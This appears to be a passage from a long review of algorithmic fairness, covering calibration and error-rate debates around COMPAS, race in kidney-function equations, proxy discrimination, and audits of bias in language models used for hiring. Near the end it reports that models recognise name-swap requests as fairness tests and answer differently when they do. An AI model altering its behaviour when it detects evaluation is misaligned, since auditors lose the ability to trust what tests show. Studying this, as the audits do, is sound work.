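This is a convincing argument that unequal error rates are not in themselves unfair. Hedden acknowledges that it has limits, because rooms have no history of oppression and being in a room doesn't change how a person's coin lands, whereas race can affect both what people do and what a questionnaire records about them. He also accepts that a gap in error rates can be evidence that something else is unfair.

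In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply to Hedden, which holds that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. One relevant difference is that once a coin's chance of heads is known, nothing more can be learned that would help predict the flip, but there is nearly always more to learn about a person. Suppose the labels in room B were crude. Half of the coins marked 0.6 always land heads and the other half have a chance of only 0.2, while the coins marked 0.4 are an equal mix of 0.8 and 0. The labels are right on average, so the method is calibrated, and it still gets 40 per cent of room B wrong. With precise labels it would get only 10 per cent wrong. If someone had measured the coins carefully in room A and carelessly in room B, the people in room B would have good reason to complain, but checking calibration would not reveal the problem.

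A tool can be calibrated while using almost no information about individuals. In the example with two groups of 1,000, it could give everyone in the first group a score of 50 per cent and everyone in the second a score of 20 per cent. Hedden doesn't claim that calibration is enough for fairness, and he notes that it can conflict with another plausible requirement, that a tool should ignore group membership. If the coins had no labels, and one knew only that the chance of heads was 0.1 in room A and 0.3 in room B, a tool could be calibrated only by scoring people by their room. He would be inclined to drop the requirement to ignore group membership.

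### What a calibrated score means

Hedden argues for calibration on the grounds that, without it, the same score would be different evidence about people from different groups. Others make the same point by saying that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" for everyone. Hu (2024) argues in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that they don't, because everyone belongs to many groups at once.

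In Hu's example, a tool gives a score of 8 to people from eight groups of equal size. The table shows what share of each group turns out to have the trait.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

Among people with a score of 8, the share who have the trait is 80 per cent for Black people, for white people and for each age, so the scores are calibrated by race and by age. But the share is 92.5 per cent for men and 67.5 per cent for women. Emily, a white woman of 20, has a score of 8. Her chance of having the trait is 80 per cent if we go by her race or her age, 67.5 per cent if we go by her sex, and 70 per cent if we go by all three. Philosophers call the choice between such figures the reference class problem. We can use calibration by race to interpret Emily's score only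 if race is the right group to place her in, and nobody has argued that it is.

Calibrating for more groups helps, but no imperfect tool can be calibrated for every group, because one possible group is exactly the people the tool got wrong. Hu adds that if we had a general way to find the right group for each person, we could look up the person's risk directly and would not need calibration for reassurance.

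COMPAS has the same problem in practice. ProPublica estimated that 47.5 per cent of women with a high-risk rating reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 per cent of men with the same rating. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

A defender of calibration might claim only that race alone gives a judge no reason to read two equal scores differently. But judges generally also know a person's age and sex, and in Hu's table race then becomes informative again. Among 20-year-old women, the share is 60 per cent for Black women and 70 per cent for white women. A defender might also say that calibration protects groups and not individuals. Hu replies that a person with a misleading score gets little comfort from knowing that members of her group get accurate scores on average.

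Hu leaves open whether calibration matters for some other reason. It does matter as a check for errors, since a calibration comparison exposed the fault in the hospital system that predicted spending.

Some philosophers doubt that fairness always requires calibration. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that in hiring without algorithms, we don't think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement*, analyse one case in which violating calibration is unfair and one in which it isn't. Their argument depends on how the scores affect what people in each group stand to gain or lose.

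### Base-rate tracking

Benjamin Eva rejects calibration as a requirement and proposes a substitute. His counterexample, as Hu reports it, is a tool that predicts drivers' risk from their credit scores. Among drivers rated at 5% risk, the true risk is 3.75% for young drivers and 2.5% for old ones, so the tool overstates the risk for both groups, but more for old drivers. Among drivers rated at 10%, the error favours old drivers, and the two errors cancel out. Eva concludes that the tool treats neither age group better overall. Hu objects that an old driver with good credit gets no benefit from the lenient treatment of old drivers with bad credit.

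Eva's own measure, base-rate tracking, requires differences between groups' average risk scores to match the differences between their base rates. This rules out a fault that the weaker version of calibration allows. Suppose that in both groups, 60 per cent of people with a score of 90 per cent reoffend, as do 40 per cent of people with a score of 10 per cent. The weaker version is satisfied, because equal scores go with equal risk in both groups, but the scores exaggerate the difference in risk between high and low scorers. If three-quarters of one group get the high score and three-quarters of the other get the low one, the average scores are 70 and 30 per cent, while the true rates are 55 and 45 per cent. The groups' average scores then differ by 40 points although their reoffending rates differ by only 10, which violates base-rate tracking.

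*Reevaluating COMPAS* applies Eva's measure to the Florida dispute. ProPublica's table allows a rough check of the flags but not the scores. Black defendants reoffended at a rate 12 percentage points higher than white defendants, but COMPAS flagged them at a rate 24 points higher. Using any cut-off contributes to this gap, because it turns a small difference in risk into the difference between a flag and no flag, but the flag still has consequences for defendants.

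*An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) proves that base-rate tracking is strictly weaker than calibration but still conflicts with equalized odds outside trivial cases. The conflict follows from the earlier algebra. If *x* and *y* are the same for both groups, the average scores differ by (*x* − *y*) times the difference in base rates. For the two differences to match, *x* − *y* must be 1, which again means perfect prediction.

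The measure is also too weak to protect individuals. Shuffling the scores at random within each group would make them useless for telling people apart, but the group averages would stay the same. The measure may be too strong as well, because it requires a tool to treat groups differently whenever their risks differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of airport security, where everyone's bag goes through the scanner although some passengers pose more risk than others, and most people regard this as fair.

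### What unequal errors can be evidence of

Even if no measure defines fairness, a gap in error rates may be a reason to investigate further. How strong a reason depends on what besides unfairness could have caused the gap.

The philosopher Robert Long argues against using false positive rates as a measure of fairness. In a passage quoted by Hu, he grants that people who are falsely flagged can complain about the error, but denies that their group's rate shows they faced a higher risk of error because of their group. A change to the earlier example supports him. Suppose police arrest another 500 people from the first group, all harmless, and the tool correctly gives them low scores. The false positive rate falls from 15 per cent (75 of 500) to 7.5 per cent (75 of 1,000). By this measure the tool has become much fairer to the first group, but the same 75 people are still falsely flagged, and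 the police have arrested 500 more people for no good reason.

Still, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, the members of the first group who would never reoffend have done nothing to deserve a higher chance of being flagged. The philosopher David Gray Grant calls part of their predicament "evidentiary unfairness". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, living in a poor neighbourhood predicts reoffending and unpaid loans, so poor people who are reliable have trouble showing it. This seems a real disadvantage even when every score is as accurate as the available evidence allows. But the remedy is better evidence about these people, and flagging more people in other groups to equalise the rates would not provide it.

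Deborah Hellman looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives. The right cut-off depends on how bad it is to jail someone harmless compared with releasing someone dangerous, and fairness requires weighing these harms the same way for Black and white defendants. COMPAS produced about three false positives for every two false negatives among Black defendants, and about three for every four among white defendants. These ratios make it look as if jailing harmless Black people was considered less bad than jailing harmless white people.

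But everyone faced the same cut-off. A group with more high-risk members has more people above any cut-off and fewer below it, so it will tend to have more false positives and fewer false negatives even if the two harms get equal weight. Hellman therefore holds that unequal ratios suggest unfairness but do not constitute it. The result can also depend on how one calculates the ratio. In the example with two groups of 1,000, the first group has 75 false positives and 200 false negatives, and the second has 30 and 80, so the ratio of counts is the same. But the ratio of the two error *rates* is four times as high in the first group.

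Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King (2025) reach a similar position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that fairness requires whoever is responsible to care equally about the members of each group, and that a difference in the ratio of false positives to false negatives is prima facie evidence of unequal care. On this view, any fault lies with people, so one could ask Northpointe or the county how they chose the cut-off, whether they knew about the gap, and what they did when they found out.

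Seth Lazar and Jake Stone, whose account of avoidable error came up earlier, are more concerned with accuracy. They think a gap in accuracy matters more when it results from past injustice, because relying on a model that is less accurate for a disadvantaged group then reinforces that injustice. (Whether it is wrong to build on past injustice is also a question when predictions are accurate.) On their view, reasons to care about a gap can depend on a group's actual history, so a case about people in rooms can't rule them out. COMPAS was slightly less accurate for Black defendants, at 64 per cent compared with 67 per cent for white defendants. This would be unfair on Lazar and Stone's account only if Northpointe could have improved the predictions for Black defendants without unreasonably worsening them for others. A trial with additional or better data could show whether that was possible,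 which ProPublica's table can't do.

### Jail or help

So far we have assumed that a flag is bad for the person who gets it, but courts can also use risk scores to decide who gets help, such as drug treatment or job training. Chouldechova mentions a federal tool, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, that supports efforts to reduce people's risk, so a high score may lead to something that looks more like a benefit than a penalty.

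Who can complain about unequal error rates depends on what a flag leads to. Suppose a COMPAS flag adds 30 days in jail. By Chouldechova's formula for such policies, the average extra time for people who would not have reoffended is 30 days multiplied by the false positive rate, or about 13 days for Black defendants and 7 for white defendants. If the flag instead brings a place in a job programme, someone flagged wrongly gets help he didn't strictly need, and few people would call that an injustice to him. The people who lose out are those who needed help and weren't flagged. COMPAS missed 48 per cent of white reoffenders and 28 per cent of Black ones, so if anyone has a complaint about this programme, it is the white defendants.

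The same error can also harm some people more than others. A week in jail does more damage to someone who will lose a job over it than to someone on paid leave. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Long argues that fairness requires giving equal weight to the harms of error, and that if an error harms one group more, the cut-off for that group should be different. Let *B* be the benefit of detaining someone who would reoffend, and *C* the harm of detaining someone who would not. Detaining a person with risk *r* does more good than harm when *rB* is greater than (1 − *r*)*C*, that is, when *r* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*). The cut-off is 50 per cent if *B* and *C* are equal, and rises to 67 per cent if *C* is twice *B*.

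Oddly, two people with a risk of 60 per cent could then get different decisions because they belong to different groups. Where a court can find out whether a particular defendant would lose a job or a home, it would do better to use those facts directly and give the higher cut-off to the people who face the greater harm, whatever their group.

In *AI biases as asymmetries*, Waters and Honenberger also suggest choosing a measure to fit the use: false positive or false negative rates where those errors are especially damaging, as in pre-trial release or loans, and sufficiency where errors do little harm, as in advertising. The first suggestion is sensible, but the second underrates calibration. If a judge relies on scores that are inflated for one group, she will detain members of that group who are no riskier than people she releases from other groups.

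Ben Green and Lily Hu say that calling an incompatibility between statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The theorems prove that certain numbers can't all be equal, but a court may still be able to treat defendants fairly. It has options that the formula leaves out, such as collecting better evidence, ending the practice of jailing people based on a score, or offering reminders and transport to people who might otherwise miss a hearing.

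Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, asks whether using COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Pre-trial detention based on risk locks people up for crimes they have not committed, and defendants may be unable to understand or challenge their scores. Those objections would remain even if every error rate were equal. He thinks fairness measures are at best diagnostics that can alert us to discrimination in the wider decision-making process, and that developers should never treat them as constraints to satisfy. A court could satisfy equalized odds, for example, by tossing a coin for each defendant. In every group, half of those who would not have reoffended would then go to jail, and half of those who would have reoffended would go free.

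## Are people treated differently for the wrong reason?

Suppose two banks turn down the same 100 people, one because they have unpaid debts and the other because of their race. The banks' error rates are identical, but most people would say that only the second bank discriminated. The difference is the reason for the decision. A bad reason can be hard to recognise, because taking account of a person's group is sometimes harmless or even required, and a decision can be objectionable without mentioning any group.

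### When a system should tell groups apart

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that it is too strict to require a system to give the same answer whatever a person's race, sex or religion. For example, the American military draft applies to men and not to women, so a chatbot that described the same duty for both would be wrong. They report that Claude gave identical military fitness requirements for men and women, and that Gemini suggested the British actor Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of the last emperor of China. Of the 37 earlier fairness tests for language models that they reviewed, 32 rewarded models for ignoring group differences.

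Their own test has eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The right answer singles out one group in half of each set and treats both groups the same in the other half. One question is about a clothing shop that bans its staff from wearing headwear. Could it refuse to let an interviewee wear a baseball cap, a hijab, or neither? The right answer is the cap, because US law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious practice.

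Each model gets two scores. Difference awareness is how often it picks the right group when the groups really differ. Contextual awareness is the number of those right picks divided by the sum of those picks and the times the model singled out a group when it should have treated both alike. A model that picks the right group in 600 of the 1,000 questions where the groups differ, and wrongly singles out a group in 200 of the others, scores 60 per cent on difference awareness and 600/800, or 75 per cent, on contextual awareness. Random guessing scores about a third on both.

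Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o looked fairest on popular existing tests, scoring at least 0.95 out of 1, but they rarely scored above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Telling models to be unbiased usually made them do worse. For example, a model that had correctly said women were over-represented in an occupation would then say that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences also made them single out groups when they shouldn't have.

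Those models are now two years old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. But the criticism of the older tests still holds, because a model can pass a test that rewards treating groups the same by getting facts wrong. Half of the new sets test values, which makes them more contestable. One is based on the assumption that some under-represented groups deserve extra recruitment efforts, and an opponent of affirmative action would reject many of the answers it scores as correct. Wang and colleagues sensibly advise against averaging the sets into one score.

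### Race in the kidney equations

Medical experts have changed their minds about whether race is a valid reason to adjust estimates of kidney function. Doctors use the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. In the studies behind the standard American equations, Black participants had more creatinine on average than other participants whose kidneys worked equally well. The developers therefore added a race term, which in the 2009 version multiplied a Black patient's estimate by 1.159. The usual explanation was that Black people have more muscle, which produces creatinine, but there was little evidence for this.

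The race term made Black patients look healthier than other patients with the same blood test. In the United States, people can start building up time on the kidney waiting list once their estimate falls to 20 (healthy young adults are usually above 90). A Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 got 18 × 1.159 = 20.9, and couldn't start building up time until the disease got worse. Critics also objected that race is a crude social category and a poor measure of muscle mass. In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation without race.

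The change did not make the estimates equally accurate. Inker and colleagues, who developed the new equation, reported in 2021 that the old one had overestimated Black patients' kidney function by a median of 3.7 units and other patients' by 0.5. The new one underestimates it by 3.6 for Black patients and overestimates it by 3.9 for others. So the gap between the groups grew but reversed, and Black patients now tend to reach the transplant threshold sooner. A lower estimate also has drawbacks, since it can rule out a drug or stop a healthy person from donating a kidney. In January 2023 the national transplant network began requiring hospitals to restore the waiting time that Black patients had lost. By March 2024 more than 14,000 of them had received extra time, two years on average.

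Race was a proxy for something the blood test didn't measure. Inker and colleagues found that adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, made the estimates of kidney function more accurate and narrowed the difference between the groups. The case for using race is much weaker when a better measurement like this is available. Mentioning sex in an answer about the draft is different because the law itself refers to sex.

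### What makes a ground wrong

Philosophers disagree about why it is wrong to turn someone away because of race. In *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), the legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson argues that it is wrong because it is disrespectful, as when an employer gives a Black applicant's interests less weight than a white applicant's. This account fits ordinary prejudice well but fits a statistical model less well, because a model has no attitudes. Any disrespect has to come from the people who built the model or chose to use it.

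Hellman's *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) looks at what an action expresses. A school principal who seats pupils by the first letter of their surnames demeans nobody, but one who seats Black pupils on one side of the room and white pupils on the other does, given the history of segregation. The principal's motives don't matter, so this account is easier to apply to machines. But it is unclear what a credit score expresses if the applicant never sees it.

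Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Born Free and Equal?* (2013) that discrimination is wrong when and because it makes people worse off. This harm-based account applies to machines as easily as to people. But suppose a racist employer rejects an applicant a week before the company goes bankrupt. The rejection may have left the applicant better off, yet he still seems to have a complaint, which the account can't easily explain.

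The accounts lead to different conclusions about a lender whose data are accurate but reflect past discrimination. Denise and Carol earn the same salary. In the 1960s, banks refused Denise's grandparents a mortgage because they were Black, while Carol's grandparents bought a house and passed on its value. Denise now has $2,000 in savings and Carol has $40,000. A bank's model, which has no data on race, correctly predicts that 12 per cent of people in Denise's position will default, compared with 6 per cent of people in Carol's. The bank earns $1,000 on a loan that is repaid and loses $9,000 on a default. It breaks even at a default rate of 10 per cent, so it lends to Carol and refuses Denise.

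The bank would refuse anyone with Denise's figures, so its refusal doesn't seem disrespectful. Turning someone down for low savings doesn't usually demean them either. The refusal harms her, but it would equally harm a man who had gambled his savings away, and she seems to have a complaint that he doesn't.

Hellman has since proposed an account that explains the difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that anyone dealing with victims of injustice has a moral reason not to carry that injustice forward or into other areas of life. The bank does what Hellman calls compounding injustice when it turns a wrong done in housing into a lack of credit. Its reason to avoid this can be outweighed, perhaps by the harm that lending would cause. Each loan to someone in Denise's position loses the bank $200 on average (0.88 × $1,000 − 0.12 × $9,000), and the borrowers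 who default may end up worse off. A small public guarantee could cover the bank's loss, but it wouldn't protect those borrowers.

Eidelson proposes instead that the bank should care about the lasting inequality between racial groups, because inequality that follows race does damage of its own. How the inequality arose then matters less. Hellman's reason applies to a white man who has no savings because the state wrongly imprisoned him for ten years, but Eidelson's hardly does. If the members of a minority arrived in the country poor after an earthquake and nobody wronged them, Hellman's reason doesn't apply, but Eidelson's does if the group stays poor.

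Eidelson's version is easier for a bank to act on, because the bank needs figures about groups, not each family's history. But it doesn't explain why Denise in particular has a complaint, since the bank could reduce the inequality just as well by lending to somebody else. Hellman's account seems better on that point. A bank could accept both reasons, and either one counts against a decision even if every number used to make it is correct.

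### When a neutral trait stands in for a forbidden one

A lender can delete race from its data and still have a model that treats applicants much as it would if race were included. Johnson, in *Algorithmic Bias*, calls this the Proxy Problem. Because American neighbourhoods are segregated, the model can use ZIP codes as a proxy for race. Deleting ZIP codes too may make the model less accurate, because they also carry legitimate information, and other traits may still serve as proxies. Johnson concludes that the problem has no purely algorithmic solution.

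A proxy is a seemingly neutral trait that stands in for a protected one, but people disagree about what counts as standing in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out four accounts and discusses them using the examples of ZIP codes and a hiring program that marks down graduates of five women's colleges.

The simplest account looks at how closely the two groups overlap. Suppose 500 of 1,000 applicants are women. All 20 applicants from the five colleges are women, but so are 480 of the other 980. Whether the colleges are a proxy for sex depends on which of these facts counts. The US Supreme Court faced a similar question in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), about a rule favouring military veterans for state jobs. Nearly all veterans were men, but the Court declined to treat veteran status as a proxy for sex, partly because many non-veterans were also men.

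On another account, whether a trait is a proxy depends on why it helps predict the outcome. If going to one of the five colleges predicts failure only because it reveals that the applicant is a woman, then it is a proxy for sex. The rationale is that a ban on using sex would achieve little if people could use a trait that is useful only because it reveals sex. But ZIP codes predict repayment partly because they track income and wealth, so by this test they are not a proxy for race, even though they are the standard example of one.

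On Hellman's explanatory account, a trait is a proxy if past injustice explains why it picks out the people it does. ZIP codes therefore count as proxies for race, as expected, because housing discrimination helps explain where Black Americans live. But past injustice also helps explain Denise's savings. Almost any financial fact about her could then be a proxy for race, which would leave the bank with very little it could consider. Johnson departs further from the statistical accounts and argues that a proxy need not even correlate with the protected trait.

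On the remaining account, a trait becomes a proxy when someone deliberately uses it to select for or against a group. The Court also relied on this idea in *Feeney*, since it found no evidence that Massachusetts had adopted the rule to exclude women. A program that learns to use ZIP codes has no such purpose, so this account would not cover most of the AI cases that worry people. It also leaves open whether an intention to help a group counts. Legal scholars disagree, for example, about whether a university may choose neutral admission criteria because they increase racial diversity.

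| What makes a trait a proxy | Women's colleges, for sex | ZIP codes, for race |
|---|---|---|
| Close overlap with the group | Only if it is enough that the graduates are women | Depends on how segregated the area is |
| It predicts only by revealing the group | Yes, if the teaching is as good as elsewhere | No, they also track income and wealth |
| Past injustice explains whom it picks out | Arguably, since many colleges once excluded women | Yes |
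| Someone uses it to select by group | Only with that purpose | Only with that purpose |

None of the four accounts gets every case right. The one based on prediction is the most useful to a developer because it suggests something to check. A lender can put income and savings into the model directly and see whether ZIP codes still improve its predictions. If ZIP codes don't, the lender can drop them. Otherwise, it should find out what information they add before relying on it.

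Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had used ten years of CVs, mostly from men, to build an experimental tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) recounts that the tool penalised CVs containing the word "women". According to Reuters, the phrase "women's chess club captain" or a degree from either of two women's colleges would count against an applicant. Engineers made the tool ignore those terms, but they could not be sure it wouldn't penalise women on the basis of others, and Amazon abandoned the project.

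An employer learns no more about an applicant's programming from membership in a women's chess club than from membership in a mixed one, so the phrase seems to have mattered only as a sign of sex. That makes it a proxy on the account based on prediction, even if nobody at Amazon wanted to exclude women. The engineers ran into Johnson's Proxy Problem, because deleting one sign of sex leaves in place the pattern that made it useful.

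### Can anyone isolate race or sex?

All of this assumes that we can separate sex from the traits that go with it, which Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann deny. Suppose a program never sees applicants' sex but learns that people who studied mathematics make good programmers. Most people would say that sex plays no part in its recommendations. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that society steers men toward mathematics and women away from it, so being likely to study mathematics is part of what it is to be a man in that society. If so, the program is using sex when it favors applicants who studied mathematics.

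The objection matters for any test that compares people who are alike except for race or sex. Suppose a bank refuses a Black applicant because she earns less than a white one. Her lower income could be a relevant difference between them, or it could be part of what being Black involves in an unequal society. The strong form of the objection implies that testers can learn nothing about fairness between real social groups by comparing groups by the labels in the data. On a more modest version, testers only need to state and defend what they mean by race or sex.

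Naftali Weinberger answers that we can study the *signals* of race and sex instead. An employer who reads a CV reacts to a name or a pronoun, and a tester can change the name and leave the rest of the page alone without settling what race or sex is. This seems right, and it supports the use of many hiring experiments, but it narrows what they can show. Swapping names can show whether a program reacts to "Anna", but not whether preferring mathematics graduates is fair to women. That depends on how well the degree predicts good work and on the reasons that Hellman and Eidelson give.

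### Swapping the names on CVs

Economists have long sent employers matching applications under different names. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with more than 83,000 applications in which distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. Researchers now run similar experiments on language models and have found preferences in both directions.

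Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models as hiring managers. They gave each model one applicant at a time for a real job advertisement, and it answered yes or no to an interview. The profiles came in 24,024 pairs that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in 94 per cent of pairs. Of the rest, 953 favoured the white name and 443 the Black name, a net gap of 2.1 percentage points across all pairs. It also favoured men by 1.9 points. The 13 later models either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points. Most of the later models tested for sex bias favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

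Gao and colleagues suggest that the training that companies use to shape their models' behaviour first reversed the old bias and then moved toward neutrality. That is plausible, but their study includes only one model from the older generation. According to *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), another audit, JobFair, found that seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry, and GPT-3.5 in every industry tested, so a model's age can't be the whole explanation. The same source describes a study by Rozado of 22 models and 70 professions, nearly all of which favoured women.

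Details about the employer can greatly affect how models treat applicants of different races and sexes. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found almost no gaps with simple prompts that warned models against discrimination. When they added a company's name, location and a description of its culture, gaps of up to 12 points appeared, always in favour of Black and female applicants, although the models' written reasoning never mentioned race or sex. With text from Meta's careers page, one model's preference for Black applicants rose from 2 points to 11. Three leading models showed gaps of similar size even after the page's language about diversity was removed from the text they were given.

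Karvonen and Marks also tested a proxy for race. They took the names off the CVs and added membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or at Georgetown or Emory. Models favoured the applicants from the Black colleges. The researchers then used a separate set of examples to find the pattern of internal activity that differed depending on whether the person described was Black or white, and held it at a neutral midpoint while the model processed the CVs. This greatly reduced the preference, which is good evidence that the colleges mattered largely as a sign of race.

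Other audits have found models favouring men. In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) gave mid-sized open models 332,044 Indian job advertisements and asked which of two equally qualified candidates to interview, "Mr. X" or "Ms. X". One model chose the woman 1.4 per cent of the time and another 87.3 per cent, but most favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs. The models were given no CVs, so only sex distinguished the candidates. A forced choice like this brings out stereotypes about jobs that may hardly affect a decision about whether to interview one applicant with a detailed CV.

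Models also tend to favour men when asked about pay. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave models from 2023 and 2024 the same CVs and asked separately about hiring, qualifications and pay. Overall, the models were 14 per cent more likely to hire women and usually rated them better qualified, but most offered them less money. The pay gap averaged under 3 cents in the dollar across all industries.

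Keita and colleagues found a similar pay gap in November 2026. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs and asked five models, playing two kinds of recruiter, to estimate a salary. The male versions got estimates between 1.0 and 2.8 per cent higher in all ten combinations of model and recruiter. But those versions also used more stereotypically masculine words, such as "decisive" and "technical lead" rather than "empathetic" and "people manager". In a follow-up with 300 CVs, the researchers varied the words and the names separately. Masculine wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations they tested, whereas a male name, title and pronouns clearly did so in only four. Much of the gap therefore came from how the CV described the person. An employer might defend paying a technical lead more, but would find it much harder to defend paying someone more because of a male name or title.

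*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found very little difference in how newer models treat different groups. The researchers sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. About two of their 36 planned comparisons between groups would look significant by chance alone, and none did after they corrected for this. Being listed first among four applicants raised an applicant's ranking by about a tenth of a place, an effect at least comparable to any they found for race or sex.

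Vohra and Ravikiran were partly following up *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), which found that the form of the question could reverse the result. When 14 models rated charity appeals one at a time, they favoured minorities, but when they ranked appeals side by side, they put some minority groups lower. Vohra and Ravikiran did not find this reversal in hiring, lending or triage. Their hiring data rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one Lukk reported, but their lending and triage data do not.

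| What the models had to do | Who did better |
|---|---|
| Say yes or no to one applicant, 2023 model | White and male names, by about 2 points |
| The same, models from 2024 to 2026 | Black and female names, by up to 3.0 and 5.8 points, or nobody |
| The same, with details of the company | Black and female applicants, by up to 12 points |
| Choose between "Mr. X" and "Ms. X" | Men, in most of the models |
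| Estimate a salary | Men, by 1.0 to 2.8 per cent |
| Rate, accept or rank, five models from 2026 | No significant difference |

Some of the disagreement may arise because models recognise the test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed a model four identical applications under different names, it ranked them equal every time. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, models described it as a fairness or bias test in 89 per cent of cases. Lukk found that when models divided $10,000 between charity appeals, the racial gap was $36 if only the names differed, but $121 if the appeals differed too. Employers who want to know how a system treats applicants should therefore test it on varied, realistic CVs, with the same question and company details they will use in practice.

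Gao and colleagues conclude that neither direction of preference is desirable. The preferences for Black applicants in these audits are a poor way to correct an injustice, even for someone who shares Eidelson's concern with group inequality and thinks employers should be correcting it. Unlike with a deliberate policy, nobody chose the size of these preferences or stated a reason for them, and adding a paragraph from a careers page can change them.

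### Treatment and effect

The law distinguishes treating people differently on a forbidden ground (disparate treatment in the US, direct discrimination in Europe) from using a neutral rule that has unequal effects (disparate impact in the US, indirect discrimination in Europe). Swapping applicants' names tests for different treatment. An employer can defend an unequal effect in the US by showing that the requirement is related to the job and necessary for the business, and in the EU by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court confirmed that members of majority groups need no extra evidence to bring a discrimination claim, so a preference for Black or female applicants carries legal risk too. An executive order of April 2025 made cases about unequal effects a low priority for federal agencies, but it did not repeal the statute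 that lets applicants sue employers. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge ruled that Workday, whose screening software is widely used by large employers, must face class-action claims of discrimination by race, sex and age. They add that New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and that the EU's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk and requires them to be assessed and monitored. Those duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

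Unequal effects can appear even when a system sees no names that a tester could swap. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examines real decisions by the vendor pymetrics, which screens applicants by how they play online games. The games contain no overt information about race, and the company tries to remove bias from each model it builds, but 10.6 per cent of positions still showed an adverse impact on Black applicants. Of all Black applicants, 31 per cent had applied for at least one of those positions. These figures don't prove that the games are unfair, which depends on whether the scores predict good work in the particular job and whether another test would predict it equally well while turning away fewer Black applicants.

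## Does the way the system decides fall short?

If a teacher marked a pile of exams without reading them and happened to give every pupil the right grade, the pupils would still have a complaint about how the teacher reached the grades. They would have this complaint even though no group did worse than another and the teacher had no forbidden reason for any mark. Waters and Honenberger would say that the teacher violated a process ideal.

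### Which standards apply

Some process ideals are standards of good reasoning. A system's answers should be consistent with one another and should not change with order or wording that carries no information, and its probabilities should obey probability theory. Other process ideals concern what a decision-maker owes the person judged, such as looking at their own case or giving them reasons. Organisations can also adopt their own standards. In *AI biases as asymmetries*, Waters and Honenberger imagine a food charity that has promised to rank applications by need and then by distance, but ranks those from some districts last regardless of need. Nobody could have insisted that the charity choose exactly the ranking it promised, but once it has announced that ranking, applicants can expect it to be followed.

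To decide whether a standard of reasoning applies, one can ask whether the feature in question could be evidence. The order of two essays on a desk is strong evidence of their quality if an earlier reader put the better one on top, but not if someone shuffled them. A decision-maker's duties to the person judged depend more on the stakes and on who is deciding. A court setting bail owes the defendant a hearing, which a film website doesn't owe anyone.

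Waters and Honenberger write that whether a process fault in a model is acceptable usually depends on whether its outputs are still accurate and reliable. This standard works for faults of reasoning, which matter mostly as warnings of later errors. For example, a model that tends to pick the first option will look accurate on a test where the first option is usually right, and then fail elsewhere. The standard works badly when the fault is a failure to give people what they are owed, because it would excuse the teacher, whose grades were all accurate.

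### Style and order

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked five language models to choose between two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a language model. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Because the item was the same, a preference could only come from the description. Each model saw every pair twice, with the order swapped. For comparison, 13 research assistants made choices without knowing who had written which description.

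| | People chose GPT-4's text | Models chose GPT-4's text |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% |
| Scientific papers | 61% | 78% |
| Films | 58% | 70% |

People also tended to prefer GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries, so the models may prefer them partly because they are better written. That explanation doesn't work for products, where people mostly preferred the human sellers' descriptions. Thirteen people is a small sample, but a gap of 53 points is hard to attribute to chance. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

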